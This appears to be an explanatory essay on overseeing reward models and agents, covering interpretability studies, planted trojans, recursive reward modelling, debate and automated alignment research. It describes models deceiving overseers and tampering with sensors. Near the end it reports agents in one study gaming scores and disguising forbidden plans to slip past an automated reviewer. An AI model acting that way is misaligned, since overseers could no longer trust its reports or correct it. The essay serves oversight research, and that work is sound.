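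One proposed solution is to show the overseer the agent's thought processes as well as its output, so that the overseer has all the information the agent has. LessWrong's *informed oversight*, a reference page on a forum about rationality and AI, points out that the overseer then has to understand something about the agent's mental architecture. Hubinger's scheme has the same difficulty. A person can see every activation that went into a score and still not understand the reasoning, just as someone can read every line of a research proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct.

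In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano describes an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or refuse and permanently give up many of the things the AI could do.

A person who can't judge a feature has a similar choice. They can leave its weight alone and trust the judgement they were supposed to check, or they can set the weight to zero, which may remove good advice along with bad. Sometimes they can wait for evidence, as the bank could by finding out a year later how customers who repaid early had fared. Waiting is reasonable when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, but it is of little use when the first bad outcome could be a catastrophe.

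### Knowledge that never reaches the score

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, describes a more extreme case. A model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and planning software searches for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of these actions would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people regardless of what is happening. The model may "know" about the tampering, but people can't see it in the predicted images. The report's question is how to train the model to reveal such knowledge.

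Preference data can make this problem worse. People who rate the images will give high ratings to scenes from a tampered camera. A reward model trained to predict those ratings must therefore score the scenes highly to keep its loss low, even if its activations distinguish them from real ones. It will also do well on held-out human ratings, because those contain the same mistake.

A person with transparency tools could try to find out whether the model's activations distinguish camera tampering from ordinary cases. They could tamper with some cameras on purpose, record the activations and fit a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain the information. But the person can only stage kinds of tampering they already know about. The probe may have learned to detect only those methods, and the person cannot test it on a method that nobody has recognised.

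In a talk that Gerlach announced as *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano argues that eliciting what a model knows would achieve much of what is needed to deploy powerful AI safely, even if it worked only in the most straightforward cases. In those cases, there is little doubt about what the model knows or how to describe it to a person. For example, a model that predicts the next frame of a video may work out the positions and speeds of the objects in it.

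The hedging edit by Fein and colleagues brought out knowledge of this kind in a reward model, but the researchers could confirm it only because they had the correct answers to the questions.

According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to find out what a model knows is some version of asking it what it thinks. An ordinary reward model outputs only a number, so a person can't question it. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* discusses a proposal to train the agent to explain its actions by rewarding informative explanations. Saunders notes that the incentives are wrong when a good explanation would lower the overseer's opinion of the action. Someone who relies on the agent's explanations is also no longer working alone.

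### Faults that nobody thought to look for

Most tests of reward models start with a suspected fault. Nadaf's library tests for preferences about length, confidence, formatting, flattery and repetition. By default, it uses ten pairs of answers in total, and Nadaf recommends that users supply their own. Other researchers use similar lists, nearly all of which include length, probably because it is easy to measure. A reward model could pass every test on these lists and still add points whenever a draft recommends one of the bank's own products.

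The library also includes a tool that looks for gaps in the tests. The user lists the qualities that a good answer should have, and the software estimates how well the available tests cover each one. It flags the poorly covered qualities as likely to get worse when a policy is trained for a higher score. This could help someone who listed impartial advice but forgot to test for it, but not someone who also forgot to list it. Nadaf hasn't yet checked the tool's predictions, but proposes to leave one quality out of the tests on purpose, train a policy and see whether that quality gets worse.

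A person can look for faults without suspecting a particular one, by scoring every word in the vocabulary or reading an autoencoder's features in order of weight. These methods can turn up surprises, as when Christian and colleagues found that reward models gave very low scores to words for minority groups. But the person still has to recognise a fault, and each method searches only a limited space. An autoencoder, for instance, is unlikely to have a clear feature for something absent from the texts it was trained on.

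### What people miss when they can see inside a model

Researchers have tested whether explanations help people notice faults, mostly with models much simpler than a reward model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model added up a few numbers, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. All participants saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula.

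People who saw a two-term formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They didn't follow its predictions any more closely than people who saw only the predictions of an eight-term model, although following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added the full amount for every bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see the formula, where the fault was visible, corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices a tenth as high.

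In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it came back, except among participants who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people too much to read, so they overlooked the odd combination of rooms. They suggest that people should make their own judgement before looking at the model's internals. Someone inspecting the bank's reward model could likewise judge each draft before looking at its score and the points behind it.

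The participants were members of the public who earned between $1 and $2.50, and their task was to price apartments, not to look for faults in the model. The researchers used the formula to find a fault. They saw how much the model added for a bathroom and designed the unusual apartments to exploit it. A visible formula evidently helps someone looking for where the model will fail, even if it distracts someone doing another task.

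### Whether explanations reveal an unknown shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, directly tested whether people can find a model's faults. They trained image classifiers to rely on a cue that should have been irrelevant, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Then 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, judged dog-breed classifiers. The researchers told only some of the participants about the possible cues.

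Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or none. They rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
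| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and were shown the importance of named concepts rejected the faulty model. Among people who didn't know about the cues, saliency maps and named concepts lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so the explanations may have made them slightly more cautious. But a one-point difference is weak evidence, because people who knew about the cues and saw no explanation rated the faulty model one point higher than the sound one.

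The researchers also compared saliency maps by computer and found that the maps often highlighted the hospital tag even when the classifier didn't use it. The similarity of these maps to one that marks only the tag ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, where identical images score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. A person who saw a bright patch on the tag could easily reject a sound classifier.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for finding unknown cues. It proposes a measure that compares explanations of models that rely on a cue with explanations of models that don't. This can establish that the explanations contain useful information, but an overseer usually has only the suspect model and has to notice the problem without a sound copy for comparison.

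### Searching for planted faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 faults, known as trojans, in an image classifier. Each one links a trigger to a wrong answer. For example, the classifier calls any image with a smiley emoji a bullfrog, and it often mistakes a picture containing a fork for a cicada. The triggers are small patches, ordinary objects or visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin.

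Tools that analyse a fixed collection of images can't reveal a trigger that isn't in the collection. Casper and colleagues therefore tested nine tools that create new images, or new combinations of images, to make a model give the wrong answer. They surveyed 1,000 people, with 100 for each tool and another 100 who saw the results of all nine. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

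No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time. People who saw all nine did best, but not by a statistically significant margin. None of the tools worked for visual styles. Images based on neurons inside the network helped less than images based on its output. The researchers suspect this is partly because many inner neurons had little to do with the trigger. This difference gives some support for starting from a reward model's score and working backwards.

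Casper and colleagues warn that 12 trojans and a multiple-choice survey aren't enough to determine how useful these tools are. They also think real faults may be harder to find, because planting a trojan creates an unusually strong link between trigger and answer. A real overseer also doesn't get a list of eight options to choose from. But the participants were members of the public answering a short survey, and an expert with a week to run follow-up tests might do much better.

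### Human studies from 2025 and 2026

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), 16 students with no special knowledge of the field spent about two hours each looking at sparse autoencoder features from image models. They answered yes, maybe or no to whether they could interpret each feature. Such ratings measure whether a feature's examples seem to have something in common, but not whether a person could use the feature to predict the model's behaviour or find a fault.

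Kerrigan and colleagues came closer to the overseer's task when they tested SAEfarer with five PhD students who worked on interpretability. Each student spent 30 minutes exploring a news classifier with 6,144 features, which would be enough time to inspect 15 features at two minutes each. The researchers then interviewed the students about the tool, but didn't measure whether the students found real faults or how much they would have found without it.

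The interviews still reveal practical problems. Some features had no clear meaning. Students who copied a highlighted phrase into the test box sometimes got a different activation, because the feature also depended on the rest of the article. They also found features linked to many classifier errors that seemed reasonable. The tool showed only a few words around each highlighted one, so they couldn't tell whether the classifier or the label was wrong. Most of them wanted to see all the features active in a text, instead of one feature at a time.

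One student thought that the quality of the autoencoder would limit the tool's usefulness. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) finds that how well an autoencoder separates features depends on design choices that can seem incidental, and recommends more caution in interpreting single features. A person who reads one feature at a time may therefore be reading one that a slightly different autoencoder would have split or merged with another.

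None of these experiments tested people on a reward model. The human raters in *SAFER* did read features from one, but they didn't search for unknown faults.

For a more direct test, researchers could follow Casper and colleagues and plant faults in a reward model, such as extra points for recommending the bank's products. Two groups would search for the faults for the same number of hours. One group could only submit texts and read the scores, while the other could also use transparency tools. The researchers would count the planted faults each group found and its false alarms. They would also need to include some reward models with no planted faults. Otherwise, a person who always reports a problem would look like a good inspector.

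## Oversight in which a model helps the person

A person who lacks the time or knowledge to inspect a model alone can have another model do part of the work. Most of the schemes that Hubinger compared with unaided inspection use such help. They differ in which model helps, when the inspection happens and whether its result is used in training.

### A person with an earlier version of the model

Intermittent oversight adds to a training method called imitative amplification. Hubinger writes Amp(M) for a person who answers a question with the help of a model M, and M learns to give the same answer by itself. Suppose a customer asks the bank whether to repay a mortgage early. The person asks M what the repayment charge would be, asks it separately how much interest the customer would save, and combines the two replies. M then learns to give the combined answer directly. The person can then use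 the improved M to answer harder questions, and M learns from those answers too.

The developers periodically update the version of M that the person consults, which also changes the answers M has to imitate. At each update, a person with access to a previous version of M inspects the current one, using transparency tools and searching for inputs that make it misbehave. The previous version could, for instance, read the sample texts for thousands of features and pick out any features that respond to signs of being monitored. If the person finds a problem, the developers can fix it or change their approach.

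Imitative amplification has no learned reward model, so the person inspects only M. Hubinger notes that the same periodic checks could be used with recursive reward modelling, which does have a learned reward model.

### Training on the overseer's judgement

Relaxed adversarial training applies oversight throughout training rather than only at separate inspections. It trains M to imitate Amp(M) and, at the same time, to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) assigns to M.

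Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input on which the model misbehaves, but some of these inputs can't be produced in advance. Paul Christiano gives the example of an agent that behaves well until it receives a message containing the prime factors of a particular large number that nobody has managed to factorise. The agent can recognise the factors by multiplying them, but a tester can't write the message. Relaxed adversarial training lets the overseer describe the input instead, as "a message that contains the factors", and estimate what the agent would do if it received one.

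The penalty is the probability that the situation will occur, multiplied by the probability that M would behave unacceptably if it did. If the overseer puts these at 0.1% and 40%, the penalty is 0.0004. A very unlikely situation adds little even if M would certainly misbehave in it. Nobody can run M on a situation that exists only as a description, so the overseer has to estimate M's behavior largely from its internals, which requires good transparency tools.

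Hubinger thinks that constantly training M away from deception might prevent it from developing, whereas intermittent oversight may have to catch a model that became deceptive since the last check and is already hiding it. Training on the overseer's judgement also makes M more likely to pass, although it may take much more of the overseer's time. As with training on any detector, M may learn to look acceptable without becoming acceptable. Hubinger leaves open whether this kind of training would make models easier or harder to interpret overall.

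### Agents that help judge the next agent

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, begins with an agent A₁ trained on the user's own feedback. A₁ then helps the user judge the work of a second agent, A₂, which helps the user judge A₃, and so on. The helper can summarise large amounts of material, supply background information, solve parts of the problem or interpret the next agent's internals.

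One example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and developers can train agents for them with ordinary reward modelling.

The user has to divide the judgement so that the parts cover all of it. If no helper checks whether the bank's drafts mention fees, training gives the agent no incentive to get fees right. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a list of things to check and another look for omissions.

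They also leave open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. If each round had a 5% chance of adding a serious fault that no later round corrected, the chance of at least one such fault after ten rounds would be about 40%. Later rounds might instead correct earlier errors, for example if several helpers checked the same work or were trained to look for earlier mistakes.

In the original proposal, the user can choose whether to comment on how an agent reached its result. Hubinger's version adds relaxed adversarial training for both the agent and the reward model. This addition makes it the assisted scheme closest to the unaided one, because a person inspects the same two networks in both.

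### Debaters that inspect each other

In debate, a model called Alice argues against a copy of itself called Bob, and a human judge picks the winner. Hubinger's variant lets each debater question an earlier version of the other while the judge watches, which makes it harder for a debater to change its story halfway through. Each can also examine the other's internals with transparency tools, and can win by showing the judge evidence of deceptive or dangerous reasoning.

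Hubinger raises two difficulties with the inspection. Alice chooses the answer most likely to win, which leaves Bob to defend the next most likely one with arguments Bob doesn't believe. It is unclear what rule would forbid deception in general but allow this. The debaters also need examples of successful inspection to learn from, so developers might have to create deceptive models and train the debaters to catch them.

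The table compares these four schemes with the unaided one.

| Scheme | Who inspects whom | When | Help | Use of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided inspection | A person inspects the reward model and the agent | During training | None from the model | Feedback to the reward model; a faulty agent may be discarded |
| Intermittent oversight | A person inspects the current model | Whenever the imitation target changes | A previous version of the model | Developers fix the fault or change their approach |
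| Relaxed adversarial training | A person judges the current model | Throughout training | A version of the model | Training lowers the estimated risk of catastrophe |
| Recursive reward modelling | A person judges the next agent's work, and possibly its internals | While each agent trains | Agents trained on simpler tasks | The next agent's reward model learns from the judgement |
| Debate with transparency tools | Two debaters inspect each other | During each debate | The debaters' evidence and arguments | The judge's verdict rewards one debater |

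### What the help is meant to provide

The simplest benefit of a model's help is that more can be inspected. Reading one large dictionary of features would take a person more than a year, but many copies of a model can read it in parallel. The model may also have information the person lacks, such as the rules on early repayment.

The more ambitious hope is that a person with help can judge work they could not judge alone. Leike and colleagues explain this by analogy with logic. In plain reward modelling, an agent proposes an answer and the user checks it, which is like settling a claim of the form "there is an x that works". For example, finding a route that visits every town on a map exactly once can take a very long search, but checking a proposed route is quick.

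Some claims are harder to check. "There is a draft with no serious error" has the form "there is a draft x such that, for every objection y, y is not a sound objection to x". The user can't go through every objection. With a helper, the agent supplies the draft, the helper supplies the best objection it can find, and the user only has to decide whether that objection is sound. Each further level of helpers adds another "there is" or "for every".

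Hubinger cites a similar proof for debate, which shows that arbitrarily strong debaters who can cross-examine each other could convince a judge with limited computing power of the right answers to a vast class of problems. He adds that no trained model is arbitrarily strong. The argument for helpers has the same gap, because if the helper misses the fatal objection, the user will approve a bad draft with more confidence than before.

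### When the trainee outgrows its overseer

In intermittent oversight, the person who inspects M has a helper at least as good as the one used to produce the answers M learned to imitate. This guarantees that the overseer is at least as strong as any target M trained on.

This doesn't make the overseer as strong as M. When a reader of the blog version asked whether there was a guarantee, Hubinger replied that the overseer is stronger than the target, but that nothing shows that the target is stronger than the model. M can surpass its targets by finding a much more compact way to do the same work. Suppose a person and an early M need an hour and forty consultations to answer a question, and a later M answers it equally well in a few seconds. Given an hour, the later M may be able to do far more than the pair that taught it. Hubinger thinks the method needs such compression to compete with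 other ways of training, so developers can't simply prevent it.

Even an overseer stronger than M could fail if hiding a fault is easier than finding it. For example, the agent that waits for the factors of a huge number only needs to multiply, but an overseer would have to factorise the number to trigger the bad behaviour, and even a much stronger overseer might be unable to. The overseer could instead look inside the agent for the part that does the multiplication. Hubinger says that whether hiding or finding is easier will probably depend on the transparency tools available.

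### Whether the helper can be trusted

The main objection to assisted oversight is that the person needs a trustworthy helper. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), published by FAR.AI, points out that most alignment schemes implicitly rely on helper systems that are already aligned, and argues that machine learning systems are exploitable by default. Even an aligned helper could therefore fail, because the model being trained is rewarded for satisfying the helper and may discover how to fool it.

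The danger is greater when the helper is a version of the model being trained. The commenter who worried that a model might suddenly decide to hide its goals added that the previous version, when asked to inspect it, might make the same decision. Hubinger suggested checking for myopia as a remedy, so the assisted scheme needs that check too.

How developers train a helper also affects what it is good for. Hubinger thinks a model trained to win a person's approval might give more useful information during an inspection, or might become better at fooling the person and hiding its reasoning.

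A helper can also be wrong without any hidden aim. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets aside sabotage and argues that automated safety research could still contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The argument is about vague tasks where nobody can reliably tell good work from bad. Developers would then be confident that the next system was safe when it wasn't, which is worse than knowing they had failed.

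#### Weaker or separate helpers

Developers can choose a helper that is too limited to plan a deception, or one they have already inspected. In recursive reward modelling, each helper has a simpler and narrower task than the agent it helps to judge. Another of Hubinger's schemes uses two models. The first learns to answer questions, helps a person predict what the second will do, and helps inspect the second for dangerous behaviour. The developers deploy the first model and discard the second.

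A weaker helper is easier to trust but also easier to outwit, because a model too weak to deceive anyone may also be too weak to recognise a sophisticated deception.

#### Opposed helpers

Debate lets the person rely on the helpers' rivalry instead of their honesty. If only one side can win, Bob gains by exposing Alice's lies. But Bob is a copy of Alice, so they probably share blind spots. If both have learned the same mistake about mortgage law, neither will point it out. The judge also has to recognise the better case, and Hubinger warns that some true positions may be harder to defend than false ones, for example because they take more steps to argue.

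#### Claims that a person can check

The person doesn't need to trust a helper model if they can test its claims. If it reports that an apology adds two points to a draft's score, the person can delete the apology and check the new score. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) builds this kind of testing into an agent called InterpAgent, which treats each explanation of a feature as a hypothesis and records the specific tests and numerical results tied to it. The person can review that record instead of trusting the agent's name for the feature.

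Testing a helper's claims works much better for reports of faults than for reports that there are none. If a dishonest or careless helper invents a fault, the test will expose it, but if the helper doesn't mention a real fault, the person has nothing to test. A person can therefore use an untrusted helper to find problems in a reward model, but not to certify that the reward model has none.

### Critics and trained explainers

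Experiments with critic models gave early evidence that such help works. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques noticed flaws they would otherwise have missed. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained critics for computer code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that weren't there. People working with a critic reported fewer of these nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone. Both projects looked for faults in a model's answers, not in a reward model.

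*RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, applies the idea to reward models, using the score itself to train the helper. The training has four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes possible reasons why one answer scored higher than another, and a smaller language model learns to imitate them.
2. The smaller model proposes several reasons for each new pair of answers.
3. Another language model edits the answers. It adds the supposed advantage to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
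4. The reward model scores the edited answers. A reason passes if the first score rises and the second falls. The smaller model then trains to prefer reasons that passed over reasons that didn't.

The researchers tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models, with three reasons per pair. These are the shares of reasons that passed in both directions, with a 4-billion-parameter explainer:

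| Reward model | GPT-4o | Explainer after step 1 | Explainer after step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 35.6% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 35.0% | 27.1% | 41.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 38.1% | 38.0% | 42.9% |

Feedback from the reward model made a small explainer better than the much larger model it had learned from. But more than half of the small explainer's reasons still failed when tested with edits, so a person who accepted them without testing them would often be misled. A reason can also fail because the edit was clumsy, or pass because the edit changed something else.

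To look for biases, the researchers took 50 pairs of answers scored by RM-Mistral-7B, filtered the reasons and grouped them into six candidates:

- padding that repeats the same content
- polished, formal wording
- restating details from the user's message
- adding related topics that the user didn't ask about
- more definite or urgent wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

These candidate biases are more specific than "length" or "confidence", which makes them easier to test, but some may be reasonable preferences. In the paper's example, a user asks what accuracy to expect from a model, and one rewritten answer adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" with nothing to support the figure. That is a fault, but a justified figure would improve the answer. GPT-5.5 helped to filter and group the candidates, so a model helped decide what counted as a bias as well as find it, although the researchers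 say they reviewed all such material by hand.

The team then added the six faults to rejected answers and trained the reward models further on the resulting pairs. On a benchmark of tricks that fool reward models, FsfairX rose from 70.2% to 77.8%, RM-Mistral from 70.2% to 78.7% and Skywork from 76.9% to 78.0%. Extra training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised them to 74.8%, 76.2% and 77.6%. Ordinary data therefore accounted for more than half of each gain, and the explainer's findings added between 0.4 and about 3 points.

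The experiment doesn't compare the explainer with a person. Someone could read 50 pairs of answers in an afternoon, and would probably suspect padding and polished wording too. A trained explainer is more likely to outperform a person on 50,000 pairs, where it might find preferences that come up too rarely for one reader to notice.

### Automated researchers and 28 people

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which AI agents were given a whole research task. The agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had to train a small open language model to reduce one of ten known failures, such as deception, sycophancy or giving in to attempts to bypass its safeguards. Five agents worked on the same failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier results, proposed a training method,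 trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and saw the resulting score.

The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. If a model began at 40% on a benchmark and reached 70%, the method closed half of the gap. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model fails to improve on even one of them. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

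For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents hadn't used. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the result didn't generalise, so success depended heavily on people choosing several good tests.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had written a paper on at least one of the ten and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The team implemented the ideas and trained each one with three random seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

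Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea once and never saw how it performed, while the agents could see their scores and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the top score in a long list is usually partly luck. If 150 equally good methods had random measurement errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would be about 5 points too high. The team also notes that researchers at leading companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might have done better.

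In a separate test, 30 new runs started from a human idea and did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that the agents didn't need that kind of guidance, at least where they could use a benchmark to check whether they were succeeding. The researchers propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

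The study also tried a helper slightly weaker than its trainee. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. The two models scored 156 and 158 on a general capability index. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version reached 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Sonnet was also optimising for this audit, and a two-point capability gap is limited evidence about helpers that are much weaker than their trainees.

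The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In others it copied a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure. But Claude Opus 4.8, the model that ran the agents, also made the final check on the flagged cases. The team says its agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

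This is good evidence that AI systems can help correct faults that people have already defined and can measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no benchmark to improve when a failure is unknown. A person working without a model's help has the same difficulty with faults that nobody thought to look for.

### Auditing agents with and without transparency tools

Auditing experiments come closer to that problem because the investigator doesn't know what the fault is. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 language models with implanted behaviours that they don't disclose when asked. The 14 kinds of behaviour include secret loyalty to a country and excessive deference to the user. A language-model agent investigates each model, and the researchers vary its tools to see which ones help.

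Transparency tools helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that used only the target's inputs and outputs. The most effective of these used other models to write varied prompts for the target. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave investigating agents no clear advantage. It describes getting extra value from such tools as an open problem.

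These results are discouraging for Hubinger's unaided scheme. The person in that scheme has transparency tools, which added less in these experiments, but no helper models, which added more. However, the investigator in the experiments was a language model, which may be worse than an expert at using transparency tools or better at thinking of prompts. The targets were also text generators, whereas a reward model outputs a single score, which gives a transparency tool a much clearer starting point. Nobody appears to have run the same comparison on reward models.

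Another reason for caution is that the faults are artificial. In *AuditBench*, models that learned their behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and training models more thoroughly not to confess made them harder to audit. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also measures a tool by how much it improves an agent's performance. It warns that the results can vary greatly with how researchers implanted the behaviour, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

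### Work that stays with the person

Recursive schemes begin with a model that has no trusted helper to check it. In recursive reward modelling, the user trains the first agent, A₁, without a model's help, and any fault they miss could affect every later agent. This first helper can be small and narrow, which makes it the best candidate for thorough unaided inspection. Spending a year reading the features of one helper may be more useful than spending it on a reward model that developers replace every week.

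A person can also spot-check what a helper reports. Suppose a helper describes 2,000 features of the bank's reward model, and 5% of its descriptions are seriously wrong. If the person tests 60 descriptions at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of finding at least one error. At ten minutes per test, this takes ten hours. The person should choose the 60 only after the helper has finished, so that it can't take more care over those. They should also run the tests themselves, because a summary of the evidence from the same helper could contain the same mistake.

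The same method applies to a monitor. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a person could read a random sample of the 1,562 methods that the monitor didn't flag. If none of 60 sampled methods involved cheating, it would be unlikely that more than 5% of the unflagged methods did. Reading them would be slow, because the full records are too long even for a model to read in one go. The agents' short papers are an easier place to start. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and another monitor compared the description with the code.

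Spot checks of the helper's findings don't reveal what it left out. To estimate how much it omits, developers can plant faults in a copy of the reward model and count how many the helper reports. If it reports 15 of 20, it probably misses about a quarter of similar faults, although with a sample this small the true figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%. A deceptive helper might recognise the planted faults and report only those, so the person should also examine some parts of the reward model that the helper called harmless, using methods that don't depend on it, such as counterfactual drafts.
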